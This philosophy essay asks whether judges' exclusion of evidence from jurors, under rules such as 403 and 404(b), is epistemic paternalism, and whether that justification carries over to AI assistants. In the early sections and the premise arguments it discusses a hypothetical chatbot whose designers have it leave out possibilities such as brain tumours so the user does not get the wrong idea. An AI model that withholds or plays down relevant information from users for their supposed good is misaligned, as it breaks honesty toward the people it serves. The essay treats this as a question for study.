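# Is keeping evidence from jurors paternalism toward the jurors, and what follows for AI assistants?

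## How courts keep evidence from jurors, and why philosophers call it paternalism

In moral and political philosophy, paternalism means interfering with a person without their consent for that person's own good, as when a law makes drivers wear seat belts for their own safety. In 1991 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman extended the idea to belief. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with a person's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve what that same person believes, knows or understands. Goldman's central example was the courtroom, where judges keep some relevant evidence from jurors, and philosophers have treated it as the standard example ever since. It is unclear whether it is an example at all, because most of the people who stand to gain from a sound verdict are not the jurors. The question now also arises for AI assistants, which can leave something out of an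 answer so that the user does not get the wrong idea. The courtroom is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants to defend that practice.

### A burglary trial

Suppose a man is on trial in a United States federal court for breaking into a post office at night and emptying the safe. A witness saw someone of his build leaving by the back door, and the police found a crowbar in his van. He denies the charge and chooses not to testify. The prosecutor knows that he has two earlier convictions for burglary and wants to put them before the jury. The judge sends the jurors out, listens to both lawyers, and refuses to allow it. The jurors then decide whether the man is guilty, and nobody tells them about the convictions or that the judge kept evidence from them.

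The jury is the fact-finder, which means it decides what happened at the post office, while the judge decides what evidence the jury may hear. When there is no jury, the judge does both. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) sets out the rules that federal courts follow. Under Rule 104, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, may consider nearly anything in doing so, and must hold some hearings on admissibility where the jury cannot hear them. Rule 103 requires the judge, as far as practicable, to run the trial so that the jury hears neither inadmissible evidence nor hints of it. A ruling that keeps relevant evidence from the jury is called an exclusion.

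And the convictions are relevant, at least by the generous test in Rule 401, under which it is enough that evidence has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable. A man with two burglaries behind him is likelier than a man with none to have committed a third. Relevant evidence normally comes in unless some other rule or law keeps it out. Three of the rules that can do so are these:

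- Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence when the danger that it will prejudice the jury unfairly, confuse or mislead them, or waste time substantially outweighs its value as proof.
- Rule 404(b) forbids a lawyer to use a person's other crimes, wrongs or acts to show what sort of person he is and, from that, that he behaved the same way this time.
- The rule against hearsay, Rule 802, keeps out statements that someone made outside the trial and that a party now offers as proof of what they assert, unless an exception applies.

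Rule 404(b) keeps the convictions out. The prosecutor wants the jury to reason from "he has burgled before" to "he is a burglar" to "he burgled the post office", and the rule forbids that inference however persuasive the judge may find it. The rule does allow convictions to be offered for other purposes, such as proving identity, and the prosecutor could have done so if the earlier burglaries had involved the same odd trick with the alarm. The judge would then have weighed them under Rule 403 and, if they were admitted, would have had to tell the jury on request to use them only for that purpose. The jury might also have heard about the convictions if the man had testified. As the law review article *Character Assassination* notes, Rule 609 lets prosecutors use a testifying defendant's felony convictions to attack his credibility if their value as proof outweighs the unfair prejudice.

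Hearsay would come up if the witness wanted to add that her sister had recognised the man. The sister is not in court and nobody can cross-examine her, so the judge would exclude the remark unless an exception applied. The many exceptions include cries of alarm at a startling event and the last words of people who believe they are dying. The Supreme Court (2026) has also amended the rules so that, from 1 December 2026, a witness's earlier statement that contradicts her testimony is not hearsay if she can be cross-examined about it.

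### Goldman's argument

Goldman's paper, "Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society", discusses the requirement of total evidence, the plausible-sounding norm that people ought to form their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Goldman considers a natural extension of this norm to cases where one person controls another's evidence. If X has to reach a view on some question, and Y controls what evidence X gets, then Y should give X all the relevant evidence that Y can supply with negligible effort or expense. This norm concerns only what is good for belief, so Y may still withhold evidence for other reasons, such as a promise of confidentiality.

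The judge at the burglary trial breaks this norm. The two convictions are relevant by the court's own test, and reading them out would take half a minute, which is too little time to excuse withholding them. Goldman blamed the norm rather than the judge. The norm is supposed to promote true belief, but if jurors are likely to make too much of a criminal record, giving it to them can leave them further from the truth than withholding it.

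Goldman replaced it with a test of consequences. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, reports that Goldman asked when this kind of control has good results for true belief and when it has bad ones. The test is based on veritism, the view that true belief and the avoidance of false belief are the only basic epistemic goods. Goldman was the leading defender of this view.

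He also cared about who controls the evidence. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, quotes his demand that "we must have grounds for taking the agent to be an expert" before we call a particular instance of paternalism justified. Croce thinks this is the wrong demand, since a person can know a subject thoroughly and have no feel for what another inquirer needs. He imagines a distinguished mathematician who advises a younger colleague to work through a solved problem from scratch, then forgets her advice and tells him the solution a week later. Likewise, a judge who knows the law would also need to know a good deal about how jurors react to a criminal record.

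Goldman wrote that rule-makers and judges often want to protect jurors in their search for truth, and are willing to require or allow the withholding of evidence that would mislead jurors. Philosophers call this paternalism because the rules guard jurors against "their own 'folly'", much as parents put dangerous toys out of reach or spare their children certain facts. Pritchard, who quotes the passage, also reports Goldman's qualification that the main beneficiaries are the defendants, not the jurors.

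That doesn't fit well with the comparison to toys. A parent usually puts a penknife on a high shelf to keep the child from getting cut. Putting it there to keep the child from hurting someone else is also sensible, but "paternalism" is a less obvious word for it.

Goldman claimed both that some of the rules of evidence are paternalistic and that they are justified. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, distinguish calling a practice paternalistic from claiming that it is justified. Goldman still worried about the power of whoever controls the information, how far that control extends, and the rights of citizens under it.

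### Three conditions

The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in a book of 2013, turned Goldman's description into a definition, and both defenders and critics of epistemic paternalism now work with something close to it. As Croce states it, what one party does to another is epistemically paternalistic if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Interference: the act interferes with the other person's freedom to conduct inquiry as they see fit.
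- Non-consultation: the first party does not consult the other about whether to interfere in this way.
- Improvement: the first party's purpose is to make the other epistemically better off.

The burglary trial meets the interference condition fairly easily. Some juror will surely wonder whether the man has done this before. Ordinarily she would ask somebody or look him up, but jurors may do neither, and the judge has blocked the only other way she might have learned the answer. Croce uses nearly the same case, a judge who withholds a defendant's record, as an example of constrained access to information. He also mentions Shane Ryan, a philosopher who thinks an act can be paternalistic without interfering with anyone's liberty or autonomy. That dispute matters less here than in other cases, because the judge does restrict what the jurors can find out.

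Non-consultation is a little harder to establish. The judge did not ask the jurors whether they would prefer to go without the convictions, and she could hardly have asked without revealing them. Joly Chock and Matheson (2020) explain in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* that paternalistic practices proceed without the subject's prior approval. On Ahlstrom-Vij's version, it makes no difference whether the jurors would have minded, because the judge acts regardless of what they think.

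But Bernal and Axtell suggest that people who take on the role of juror willingly accept that others will withhold some information from them, as a scientist does when agreeing to a blinded experiment (one in which the researcher does not know, say, which patients received the drug). The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a rule is not paternalistic if the people it binds have approved it. So whether withholding these two convictions is paternalistic depends largely on whether a juror's general acceptance of the judge's authority counts as being consulted about them. That acceptance is a weaker form of agreement than that of the scientist, who chose the experiment and knows exactly which fact is missing.

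The improvement condition is the problematic one. It depends on purpose, so a judge who intends to improve the jurors' beliefs and fails has still acted paternalistically, though perhaps without justification. (According to Croce, Gerald Dworkin, who has written widely on paternalism, would require success instead of purpose.) Whether this judge met the condition therefore depends on why the judge excluded the convictions.

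Perhaps she was afraid that the jurors would overrate them and come to believe, wrongly or with too much confidence, that the man did it. In that case she acted to improve their beliefs. Or perhaps she was afraid that an innocent man would go to prison. In that case she acted for him, and cared about the jurors' beliefs only because his freedom depended on them. A judge can have both fears. The purpose clause in Rule 102 doesn't settle whom she acted for, because it refers to ascertaining the truth and reaching a just result without mentioning jurors or defendants.

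Whether a juror is "better off" also depends on what we count. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij count true beliefs gained and false beliefs avoided. Croce, drawing on Pritchard's work, would also count understanding and intellectual virtues. Withholding evidence might help a juror judge correctly whether the man robbed the post office but leave her with a poorer understanding of who he is, which Croce's measure would count as a loss.

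An act that meets the three conditions still needs to be justified. Ahlstrom-Vij requires the interferer to be able to show from available evidence that very probably everyone subject to the interference benefits or will benefit, compared with the alternatives. He also requires that the interferer's moral and practical reasons not conflict with the epistemic ones.

### Two arguments

The beneficiary objection is the claim that excluding evidence is not paternalism toward jurors, because the people it is meant to benefit are not the jurors. Ordinary examples of paternalism depend on a match between the person who bears the restriction and the person who gains from it. Pritchard has to arrange this match even for seat belts. He stipulates that the law's sole purpose is to protect the people wearing them, and admits that this is probably false, since an unbelted passenger in the back can injure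 whoever sits in front. According to the objection, exclusion resembles a seat-belt law whose only purpose is to protect the people in front. In steps:

1. Paternalism toward a person aims at that person's own good.
2. Exclusion aims at the good of people other than the jurors: defendants, the parties to civil cases, and everyone with an interest in accurate verdicts.
3. So exclusion is not paternalism toward the jurors.

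A companion argument concerns AI filtering, in which an AI assistant withholds, omits or plays down information it could have given its user. Suppose someone who has had a headache for a week asks a chatbot what might be causing it. The chatbot does not mention brain tumours, because its designers expect frightened people to overestimate a remote possibility. The person denied the information is also the person whose beliefs the designers hope to improve, just as the person restricted by a seat-belt law is also the person it is meant to protect.

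Philosophers discussed related cases some years ago. In a collection edited by Bernal and Axtell, Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel judge Facebook's efforts against fake news and "epistemic bubbles" to be paternalistic but permissible. In another chapter, Stephen John asks whether patients should always receive machine-learning predictions of disease uncurated.

A defender of the chatbot might point out that judges withhold misleading evidence from jurors every day, with general approval. The reply to that defence goes:

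4. The courtroom justification for withholding evidence depends on protecting people other than the jurors.
5. AI filtering for the sake of the user's own beliefs protects nobody other than the user.
6. So AI filtering of this kind cannot use the courtroom justification.

Each of the four premises has opponents, or is likely to. Premise 1 is the standard definition of paternalism, and Pritchard in effect loosens it. He concedes that defendants gain most from exclusion but still calls it epistemic paternalism, because it shares enough with the ordinary cases. In his textbook chapter *Law*, he locates the paternalism in the legal system's not trusting jurors to evaluate certain evidence correctly. The rationale he then gives is that exclusion protects innocent people from wrongful conviction, which is close to premise 2. Patrick Bondy's position, as Bernal and Axtell summarise it, also conflicts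 with premise 1. He allows that the reason for improving someone's beliefs may be to benefit other people whom that person will affect, or society at large.

Anyone who sees the rules of evidence as aids to jurors' reasoning will dispute premise 2. In *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence*, Allen and Leiter (2001) describe the rules as structuring how jurors form beliefs about disputed facts, and propose judging most of them by whether they make true beliefs more likely. If a rule protects the defendant by correcting what jurors believe, the correction might be one of the rule's aims or only a means to that protection, and premise 2 requires it to be only a means.

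Premise 4 conflicts with Goldman's view that exclusion should be judged by its effect on true belief, no matter who ultimately benefits. It also competes with the idea that jurors consent to the withholding when they accept their role, in which case their consent would justify it. Premise 5 is partly a question of fact. A user who gets false ideas about vaccines from a chatbot may later infect a neighbour, so filtering that the designers intended only to protect the user could also protect other people.

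Either argument can also fail while the other succeeds. If exclusion is paternalism toward jurors but only the protection of defendants justifies it, the argument about jurors fails, but the argument about AI assistants may still succeed. If exclusion is not paternalism toward jurors and its justification is that it makes verdicts more accurate, the objection is right about the courtroom, but premise 4 is false, and a chatbot's designers could reply that they are also aiming for accuracy.

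## What the exclusion rules are for

Premise 2 of the beneficiary objection, that exclusion aims at the good of people other than the jurors, is worded as if the rules of evidence had a single purpose. Rule 102, the purpose clause of the federal rules, lists several: fair proceedings, no unjustified expense or delay, the development of evidence law and, ultimately, truth and a just result. It doesn't match these purposes to particular rules. Drafters, judges and legal scholars have given reasons for particular rules, and those reasons differ a good deal from rule to rule.

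### Why a criminal record stays out

The Advisory Committee that drafted the federal rules defined unfair prejudice in its note on Rule 403 as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one (quoted in Bull and Watson 2018, *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*). In its note on Rule 404, the committee relied on the argument of California's law reformers that character evidence proves little, distracts jurors from what happened on the occasion in question, and lets them reward good people and punish bad ones whatever the rest of the evidence shows.

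The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view in Michelson v. United States (1948), a bribery case. The Court explained that judges keep out a defendant's bad record, even if it is relevant, because jurors give it too much weight and may prejudge him, denying him a fair chance to answer the particular charge.

Old Chief v. United States (1997) concerned a man charged with, among other crimes, possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The jury had to know that he had a felony conviction, and he offered to admit to one. The prosecutor wanted to prove that the felony was a violent assault, and the trial judge allowed it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the judge should have relied on the admission, which proved the same point without telling jurors what the man had done. The majority worried that jurors would infer from the old crime that he had probably committed the new ones, and that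 jurors who were unsure of his guilt would convict him anyway because they thought a bad person deserved punishment.

Those are different mistakes. A juror at the burglary trial might hear about the earlier burglaries and become surer than she should be that the man broke into the post office. Or she might weigh everything sensibly, conclude that he probably did it but that the prosecutor hasn't proved it, and vote to convict anyway because she thinks burglars belong in prison. In the second case, her beliefs about the post office are fine. Excluding the convictions would stop her from doing something unjust, which is a good reason to exclude them. But it would not be epistemic paternalism, because the judge would not be trying to make her beliefs more accurate. Only the first mistake gives the judge the kind of reason the improvement condition requires.

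### Rules that serve other policies

Suppose a customer falls on a shop's loose step and the owner mends it the next morning. The repair is some evidence that the step was dangerous, but Rule 407 stops the customer from using it to prove that the owner was negligent. If repairs counted against them in court, owners might prefer to leave their steps loose. Settlement offers get similar protection, since people would hesitate to make them if a jury might later treat them as confessions. Privileges let clients talk frankly to their lawyers, and courts exclude some illegally obtained evidence to discourage police misconduct. *Evidence Law as a System of Incentives* treats these effects as goals that the parties to a case will not always pursue themselves. It also notes that German courts, which place few restrictions on evidence, recognise privileges too.

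These rules don't depend on doubts about jurors. Even a jury that never made a mistake would not hear about the repair. Jurors often know less because of the rules, but nobody claims that this is good for them, so the rules can't be paternalistic toward them.

Premise 2 is therefore true of these rules for reasons other than accuracy, since they usually make the verdict in the case at hand less accurate. *Evidence Law and the Jury* (Dufraimont 2008), a study mainly of Canadian law, mentions an argument that lawyer-client privilege helps courts find the truth in the long run, because clients who trust their lawyers tell them more. But a jury that doesn't hear a client's damaging admission is still less informed.

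### Controlling juries or controlling lawyers

The traditional explanation for most of the other rules is that judges do not trust juries. James Bradley Thayer, an American scholar whose 1898 treatise shaped the modern rules, called the law of evidence "the child of the jury". He thought its main purpose was to make up for jurors' lack of skill in weighing evidence.

The legal historian John Langbein has supported Thayer's view with a history that Dufraimont retells. Until Bushell's Case in 1670, English judges could fine or imprison jurors who insisted on acquitting a defendant the judge thought guilty. After that, judges could still tell jurors what they thought of the case, refuse a verdict, argue with the jurors about it and send them back to think again. Between the mid-eighteenth century and the end of the nineteenth, judges lost most of these powers, and lawyers took over running trials.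 Langbein argues that judges began to filter the evidence before jurors heard it because they could no longer do much about a bad verdict.

If he is right, the rules exist to control jurors, but people can control someone for reasons other than her benefit. A senior pharmacist who checks a trainee's prescriptions is mainly protecting the patients. A judge who imprisoned a juror for acquitting was surely not trying to improve the juror's beliefs. If filtering evidence replaced those older methods, it may well have had the same aim, which was to get the verdict the judge thought right.

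Langbein's explanation also fits some rules badly. Dufraimont argues that the judges who developed the hearsay rule in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries worried mainly that the absent speaker had not sworn an oath and that nobody could cross-examine her. The idea that untrained jurors would overrate second-hand reports was popular among nineteenth-century judges.

A rival explanation is that the rules reflect distrust of the lawyers rather than the jurors. Nance (1988) argues in *The Best Evidence Principle* that the law expects each party to present the best evidence reasonably available on a disputed fact. But when the parties gather the evidence themselves, Nance's *Missing Evidence* points out, each has a strong incentive to filter what it collects. At the burglary trial, for instance, the prosecutor may prefer to call the witness who wants to repeat her sister's remark, because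 she is more likeable than the sister. If the judge excludes the remark, he has to call the sister if he wants the jury to hear it. If he does, the jurors can watch her answer questions, which gives them more to go on.

Dufraimont quotes Richard Friedman's objection that excluding hearsay to make a party produce the speaker will often be "a failed bluff". If the speaker has died or moved abroad, the party may be unable to produce her, and the jury then hears nothing of what she said.

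Edward Imwinkelried, another evidence scholar, emphasizes dishonest witnesses. Dufraimont finds some truth in each explanation but doubts that any one of them accounts for all of evidence law, which courts built piecemeal as problems arose. She thinks distrust of jurors is most persuasive as a reason for a rule when there are solid grounds to believe jurors misjudge the kind of evidence it covers.

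One of her best examples is the rule against involuntary confessions. She cites a count in which false confessions contributed to 27 per cent of the wrongful convictions behind the first 130 DNA exonerations in the United States. But people generally believe that innocent suspects confess only under torture, so a jury that hears a coerced confession is likely to give it too much weight. Even this rule has a second purpose, to stop officials from mistreating suspects.

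Dufraimont calls rules that rest on distrust of jurors "somewhat paternalistic". She also reports Nance's qualification that the rules are paternalistic only to the extent that they are meant to control juries. Nance thinks the law's rules have that purpose only to a limited extent.

### When a judge sits alone

The rules of evidence formally apply whether or not there is a jury. In Canada, according to Dufraimont, judges sitting alone conduct the great majority of criminal trials. If the rules exist to protect verdicts from jurors' mistakes, it is strange that they apply so often where there are no jurors. It is stranger still because a judge sitting alone normally has to look at the evidence to exclude it, and can then only try to disregard what she has seen.

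Some scholars have concluded that the rules depend less on juries than Thayer supposed. Frederick Schauer expressed this doubt in his 2006 article "On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law". Mirjan Damaška argued that judges are probably just as prone as jurors to reason from bad character to guilt, so distrust of jurors in particular can't justify the rule against it. Dufraimont replies that a rule may correct a weakness in jurors even if judges share it. She adds, citing Schauer, that a general rule may then correct judges too. Legislators and appeal courts usually decide which kinds of evidence are too misleading to allow, and the trial judge has to accept their decision just as the jury does.

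Her reply seems right, so we can learn little about why a rule exists from the fact that it applies to judges. A better question is which rules still make sense without a jury. The rule about repairs does, because the shop owner's incentives are the same whoever decides the case. So does the hearsay rule, if its purpose is to bring the sister to court. Excluding evidence as unfairly prejudicial makes much less sense. In Gulf States Utilities v. Ecodyne (1981), which Bull and Watson cite, a federal appeals court called it "a useless procedure" in a trial by judge alone. So the part of Rule 403 that deals with prejudice seems to be about jurors.

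### Excluding evidence from jurors who reason well

Economists have built models in which excluding evidence makes verdicts more accurate even though the jurors reason perfectly well. Everyone discussed so far has assumed that exclusion can do this only by compensating for somebody's incompetence or bad behaviour.

In the model of Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, jurors can be fully rational but find evidence tiring to work through. Their example is a juror who must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. To begin with, she thinks any speed from 0 to 100 equally likely. A wrong verdict costs her 100 points and a right one costs nothing. She can study two pieces of evidence:

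- The easy item costs her 5 points of effort and shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20.
- The hard item costs her 35 points and shows whether it was between 10 and 50.

Suppose she studies only the easy item. One time in five it shows that the car was going 20 or less, and she can't go wrong. Otherwise the speed was between 20 and 100, which leaves a 3/8 chance that it was under 50. She rules that the car was speeding and is wrong 3/8 of the time. Her overall chance of error is 4/5 × 3/8, or 30 per cent, which costs her 30 points on average, plus 5 for effort. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

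| What the juror studies | Chance of a wrong verdict | Her average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50 |
| Easy item only | 30% | 35 |
| Hard item only | 10% | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 |

If the judge admits both items, the juror studies the easy one and stops. If the judge excludes the easy item, she studies the hard one rather than nothing, and her chance of error falls from 30 to 10 per cent. At the burglary trial, the easy item would be the two convictions, and the hard one might be a long forensic report comparing the crowbar with the marks on the safe.

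If the easy item in the model were less informative, showing only whether the car was going 10 or less, the juror would be so unsure that she would study both items and always get the answer right. The judge would then have no reason to exclude anything. So a judge may want to exclude more from a jury that is better at reading evidence, which doesn't fit well with the idea that exclusion protects weak reasoners. Under some assumptions about effort, exclusion also doesn't help if each item makes the others more worth studying. It can help when items show the same thing, as when a toll record and a parking ticket both place a car in New York. Lester and colleagues think such overlap is likely when opposing sides build rival stories.

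Lester and colleagues conclude that the judge in their model is not paternalistic, because she is getting more work out of the jurors, not protecting them from their own mistakes. That reason is not quite enough, since Ahlstrom-Vij's definition requires only that the judge aim to make the juror epistemically better off, whether or not the juror would make a mistake, and this juror does end up with more accurate beliefs. The better reason for agreeing with them is that their judge cares only about the verdict. The juror is worse off by her own reckoning, at a cost of 45 instead of 35, and the judge ignores this because the effort of a few jurors is trivial beside society's interest in the right result. If real judges excluded evidence for this reason, premise 2 would be true of them. Lester and colleagues cite a good deal of psychology to show that thinking takes effort, but they do not show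 that judges have this in mind.

Bull and Watson drop the assumption that evidence is tiring. In their model, the trouble arises because a litigant chooses whether to show the jury a piece of evidence, and the jurors have to guess what his choice means. Suppose somebody robbed a shop at 10:00 p.m., and a stadium camera 20 miles away recorded the defendant at 9:20, which left him just enough time to make the drive. At face value the recording favours him, since an innocent man is more likely to have been at the stadium that late. But a careful robber might have gone there to appear on camera. If the jurors suspect that guilty defendants are the ones who show such recordings, they will count it against him.

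In the worst case, an innocent defendant expects the jurors to be suspicious of the recording and withholds it, while a guilty one expects them to take it at face value and shows it. The jurors believe that only innocent defendants would show it, so they become more confident that the guilty defendant is innocent and less confident that the innocent one is. None of them has reasoned badly, but they have different expectations of one another. Most defendants and jurors have never been in this position before, so there is little reason to expect them to agree.

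Whether this can happen depends on how strong the evidence is compared with what the defendant privately knows. Write q₁ for the probability that the recording exists if he is innocent and q₀ for the probability that it exists if he is guilty. At face value, seeing it multiplies the odds of innocence by q₁/q₀. Now let R be the largest factor by which anything he privately knows could favour guilt over innocence. If the jurors think that only defendants with such guilty knowledge would show the recording, they multiply the odds by q₁/q₀ and then divide by R. (This is the simplest case, where nobody can force him to disclose and the recording and his private knowledge are independent once guilt or innocence is fixed.)

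Suppose q₁ is 60 per cent and q₀ is 30 per cent, so the recording doubles the odds of innocence. If R is 1.5, even the most suspicious jurors raise the odds by a third, so every defendant who has the recording will show it, and the jury can safely take it at face value. If R is 9, suspicious jurors cut the odds to less than a quarter of what they were, and the muddle becomes possible. Bull and Watson prove that in this range the worst outcome is worse than if the jury could never have seen the recording. A court that wants to guard against the worst outcome should therefore exclude evidence that is only mildly relevant compared with what the litigant privately knows. Bull and Watson read Rule 403 as a rough version of this test.

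They also apply the model to criminal records, in an example loosely based on a California arson case in which the jury heard that the defendant had once written a bad cheque. Half of the people with such a conviction reform and half do not. The chance of committing arson is 1/5 for someone with no record, 1/10 for someone who has reformed and 1/2 for someone who hasn't, so on average the conviction points toward guilt. But the prosecutor also has a private clue about whether this defendant has reformed, and the jurors may wonder what he knows that led him to mention the conviction. The clue turns up for a quarter of reformed offenders. If it turns up for at least 55 per cent or at most 15 per cent of unreformed offenders, it is informative enough for the conviction to mislead the jury.

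This model gives premise 2 less support than the first. Bull and Watson assume that the jury wants exactly what society wants, so whatever makes the verdict more accurate is equally good for both. A rule-maker who followed their advice might be acting for the jurors, for the litigants or for everyone. The model does show that a court can exclude evidence to improve jurors' beliefs without thinking them stupid.

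### Which rules could be paternalistic

Excluding evidence under Rule 403 could be paternalistic toward jurors when the judge does it because they would overrate or misunderstand the evidence, but not when she does it to save time or to stop them from punishing someone for his past. The same distinction applies to Rule 404(b) and to the rule against coerced confessions, except that the confession rule is not paternalistic toward jurors to the extent that it exists to restrain the police.

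It is harder to say whether the hearsay rule is paternalistic. On Nance's account, the judge excludes the sister's remark to press the prosecutor for better evidence, and keeping it from the jurors is a side effect. But the better evidence is meant for the jurors, so the rule limits what they can hear, without consulting them, partly to inform them better. Read literally, Ahlstrom-Vij's three conditions for paternalism might cover the rule. That looks more like a weakness in the definition than a sign that the rule is paternalistic, since nobody is protecting the jurors from anything they might do with the remark.

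For the remaining rules, it also matters whose purpose we examine. Under Rule 403 the judge decides whether to exclude the evidence, so her reasons count. Rule 404(b) required the judge at the burglary trial to exclude the convictions whether she was worried about the jurors, the defendant or neither, so the rulemakers' purpose is the relevant one. The Advisory Committee's reasons were about how jurors think and behave, and they don't settle who should benefit. The Supreme Court was more explicit in Michelson, where it wanted to protect the defendant.

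## Whose good the withholding is for

If a judge keeps a criminal record out for the defendant's sake, as the Supreme Court wanted in Michelson, she seems not to be acting paternalistically toward the jurors. That conclusion depends on premise 1 of the beneficiary objection, that paternalism toward a person aims at that person's own good. Some philosophers use the word more broadly and call a restriction paternalistic even when the person it benefits is not the person it restricts. If exclusion is paternalistic in one of these broader senses, the objection could fail even if it is right that exclusion is for the defendant's sake.

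### Licences, cigarettes and verdicts

Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1971) introduces a wider sense of the term. He starts from roughly the standard definition, on which the reasons for interfering refer exclusively to the good of the person whose liberty is restricted, but some of the laws he wants to include don't fit it. A ban on practising medicine without a licence, for example, restricts would-be practitioners in order to protect patients. Dworkin therefore calls paternalism pure when the restricted people and the protected people are the same, as with seat belt laws, and impure when protecting some people means restricting others as well.

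The idea of impure paternalism seems to help a defender of the courtroom example. The jurors would correspond to the practitioners and the man on trial for burglary to the patient, so excluding his convictions would be impure paternalism.

Dworkin saw that someone might deny that impure paternalism exists, because any such law could be defended as preventing harm to others. He answered by comparing a manufacturer whose cigarettes give smokers diseases with one that releases pollutants into the air and harms people living nearby. Banning the cigarettes would be paternalistic because smokers could avoid the harm by not smoking, so the harm requires "the active cooperation of the victim". Banning the pollution would not be paternalistic, because the neighbours have to breathe.

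The man on trial is in the neighbours' position. If the jurors give his past convictions too much weight and send him to prison, he will not have cooperated in that harm, and he can't prevent it by making a better choice. He has some choices, but he can't choose to have no verdict. He stayed off the witness stand, which keeps the prosecutor from using the convictions to attack his credibility. He could also plead guilty, although that would be a way of accepting the harm.

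The impure category also fails to help for another reason. Dworkin holds that paternalism always limits the liberty of some people in their own interest, even when it limits other people's liberty too. A licensing law restricts practitioners, but it is paternalistic toward patients, some of whom would happily see a cheaper practitioner with no licence. If exclusion were impure paternalism, the jurors would be in the practitioners' place, and the court would be paternalistic toward the defendant. But the court isn't limiting the defendant's liberty for his own good either. His lawyer normally has to object to the convictions to keep them out. Patients can't waive the licensing law, but the defendant can usually let the convictions in if he wants the jury to hear about them, perhaps because he plans to argue that the police picked on him for his past.

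A law against drink-driving is a better comparison. It restricts drivers mainly to protect other people on the road, who can't choose to avoid a drunk driver. It also keeps some drivers alive, but a state would have good reason to pass it even if drunk drivers never hurt themselves.

Laws like this rest on the harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. Mill held that society may use force against a person to prevent harm to others, but never merely for the person's own good. Dworkin points out that this combines two principles. The first sometimes allows interference to prevent harm to others, and he assumes that only extreme pacifists and anarchists would reject it. The second, which people do argue about, forbids interference for a person's own good. If exclusion works like a drink-driving law, it needs only the first principle, and the usual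 complaints about paternalism don't apply.

One of those complaints concerns personal sovereignty, a person's authority over decisions that primarily and directly affect only her own interests. Bullock makes this complaint against epistemic paternalism in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*. She imagines someone playing physics lectures to you in your sleep so that you learn quantum mechanics without meaning to, and thinks you could rightly object even if you had wanted to learn it. But a verdict is not a juror's own business in the way her knowledge of physics is, because it primarily affects the defendant. A juror who complained that the judge was interfering in her private affairs would therefore have misunderstood her role.

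The comparison with drink-driving isn't perfect. A drunk driver drives worse than he does sober, whereas a juror who overrates a criminal record is probably doing what most people would do. Drink-driving laws also suspend a liberty the driver already had. A juror can convict someone only because the court has temporarily given her that power, so limits on how she uses it are easier to justify.

### Mixed motives

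So far the argument has treated exclusion as if judges had one beneficiary in mind, but Bullock draws two distinctions that allow for more complicated cases. First, epistemic paternalism is direct when the person interfered with is also the one who benefits, as when a doctor gives a patient a diagnosis he did not want to hear. It is indirect when someone else benefits. Her example is a tutor who falsely warns a student of a surprise exam so that the student will revise and be more use to her classmates. Second, epistemic paternalism is unmixed when the only motive is the person's epistemic good, and mixed when there are other motives too.

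Bullock classifies the withholding of evidence from jurors as mixed. She writes that one reason for it is to improve each juror's beliefs, and another, "perhaps the main reason", is to bring about justice, which benefits society, including the jury. She adds that the case would be unmixed if the person withholding the evidence cared only about what the jurors believed.

Her classification fits the wording of Ahlstrom-Vij's improvement condition, which she quotes. An interference can meet the condition if its purpose is, "exclusively or not", to make people epistemically better off. Withholding evidence would therefore meet it if the judge was thinking partly about the jurors' beliefs and partly about the defendant.

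The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, also by Dworkin, sets a stricter condition, on which someone acts paternalistically toward another person only if her sole reason for interfering is her belief that it will do that person good. (Croce takes Dworkin to require that the interference succeed, but this condition is about what the interferer believes.) On that definition, a judge who withholds evidence even partly for the defendant's sake is not being paternalistic toward the jurors. Dworkin himself asks whether the condition is too strong, and it probably is. A mother who makes her son wear a bicycle helmet for his safety, but also to spare herself a night at the hospital, is still being paternalistic.

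The objection therefore has to show that judges don't care about the jurors' beliefs for the jurors' sake, or care so little that it doesn't affect what they do. Showing that judges also care about defendants isn't enough. Bullock's label doesn't settle this, because it covers two different mixtures of motives. A doctor might tell the reluctant patient his diagnosis both so that he understands his condition and so that he takes his pills, and both motives concern the patient. A judge who excludes the burglar's record to improve the jurors' beliefs and to prevent a wrongful conviction has one motive that concerns the jurors and another that concerns the defendant. Bullock also assumes that the judge wants to improve the jurors' beliefs for their own sake, which the objection denies. She didn't need to argue for this, because her paper is about interference for a person's own good and she asks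 readers to take her examples that way.

She is right that jurors, like everyone else, benefit from living in a society with fair courts, but this can't be what makes exclusion paternalistic toward them. If a share in the general benefit were enough, almost any good law would be paternalistic toward the people who obey it. Drivers, for example, benefit from safe roads when they get out and walk. Dworkin distinguishes paternalism from a related case, in which workers might all prefer a forty-hour week but each might be tempted to work longer once the others had stopped. A law that holds them all to forty hours gives them something they already recognise as good for them. Jurors who want fair trials are in much the same position.

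### Widening the word

Pritchard concedes that defendants gain most from the exclusion of evidence, but he thinks it shares enough features with ordinary paternalism to count as paternalism. Courts have an established practice of intervening in what information jurors get, without the consent of the people concerned, to promote epistemic goods that would otherwise suffer.

Exam rules have all of these features. Universities have an established practice of stopping students from looking at their phones or at one another's answers, and they don't ask the students first. The purpose is epistemic, since the examiner is trying to find out what each student knows, which copying would prevent. But this isn't paternalism toward the students, or at least that purpose doesn't make it so. A seat-belt law, unlike an exam rule, exists for the good of the people it restricts, and Pritchard's list leaves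 that feature out. Without it, his reply to the objection just applies the word "paternalism" to more things.

Pritchard's description of defendants as the main recipients of the epistemic goods is also odd. If the man on trial is innocent, he already knows that he didn't burgle the post office, and he learns nothing about it from a well-informed jury. He benefits by going free, while the jurors, if all goes well, are the ones who gain true beliefs.

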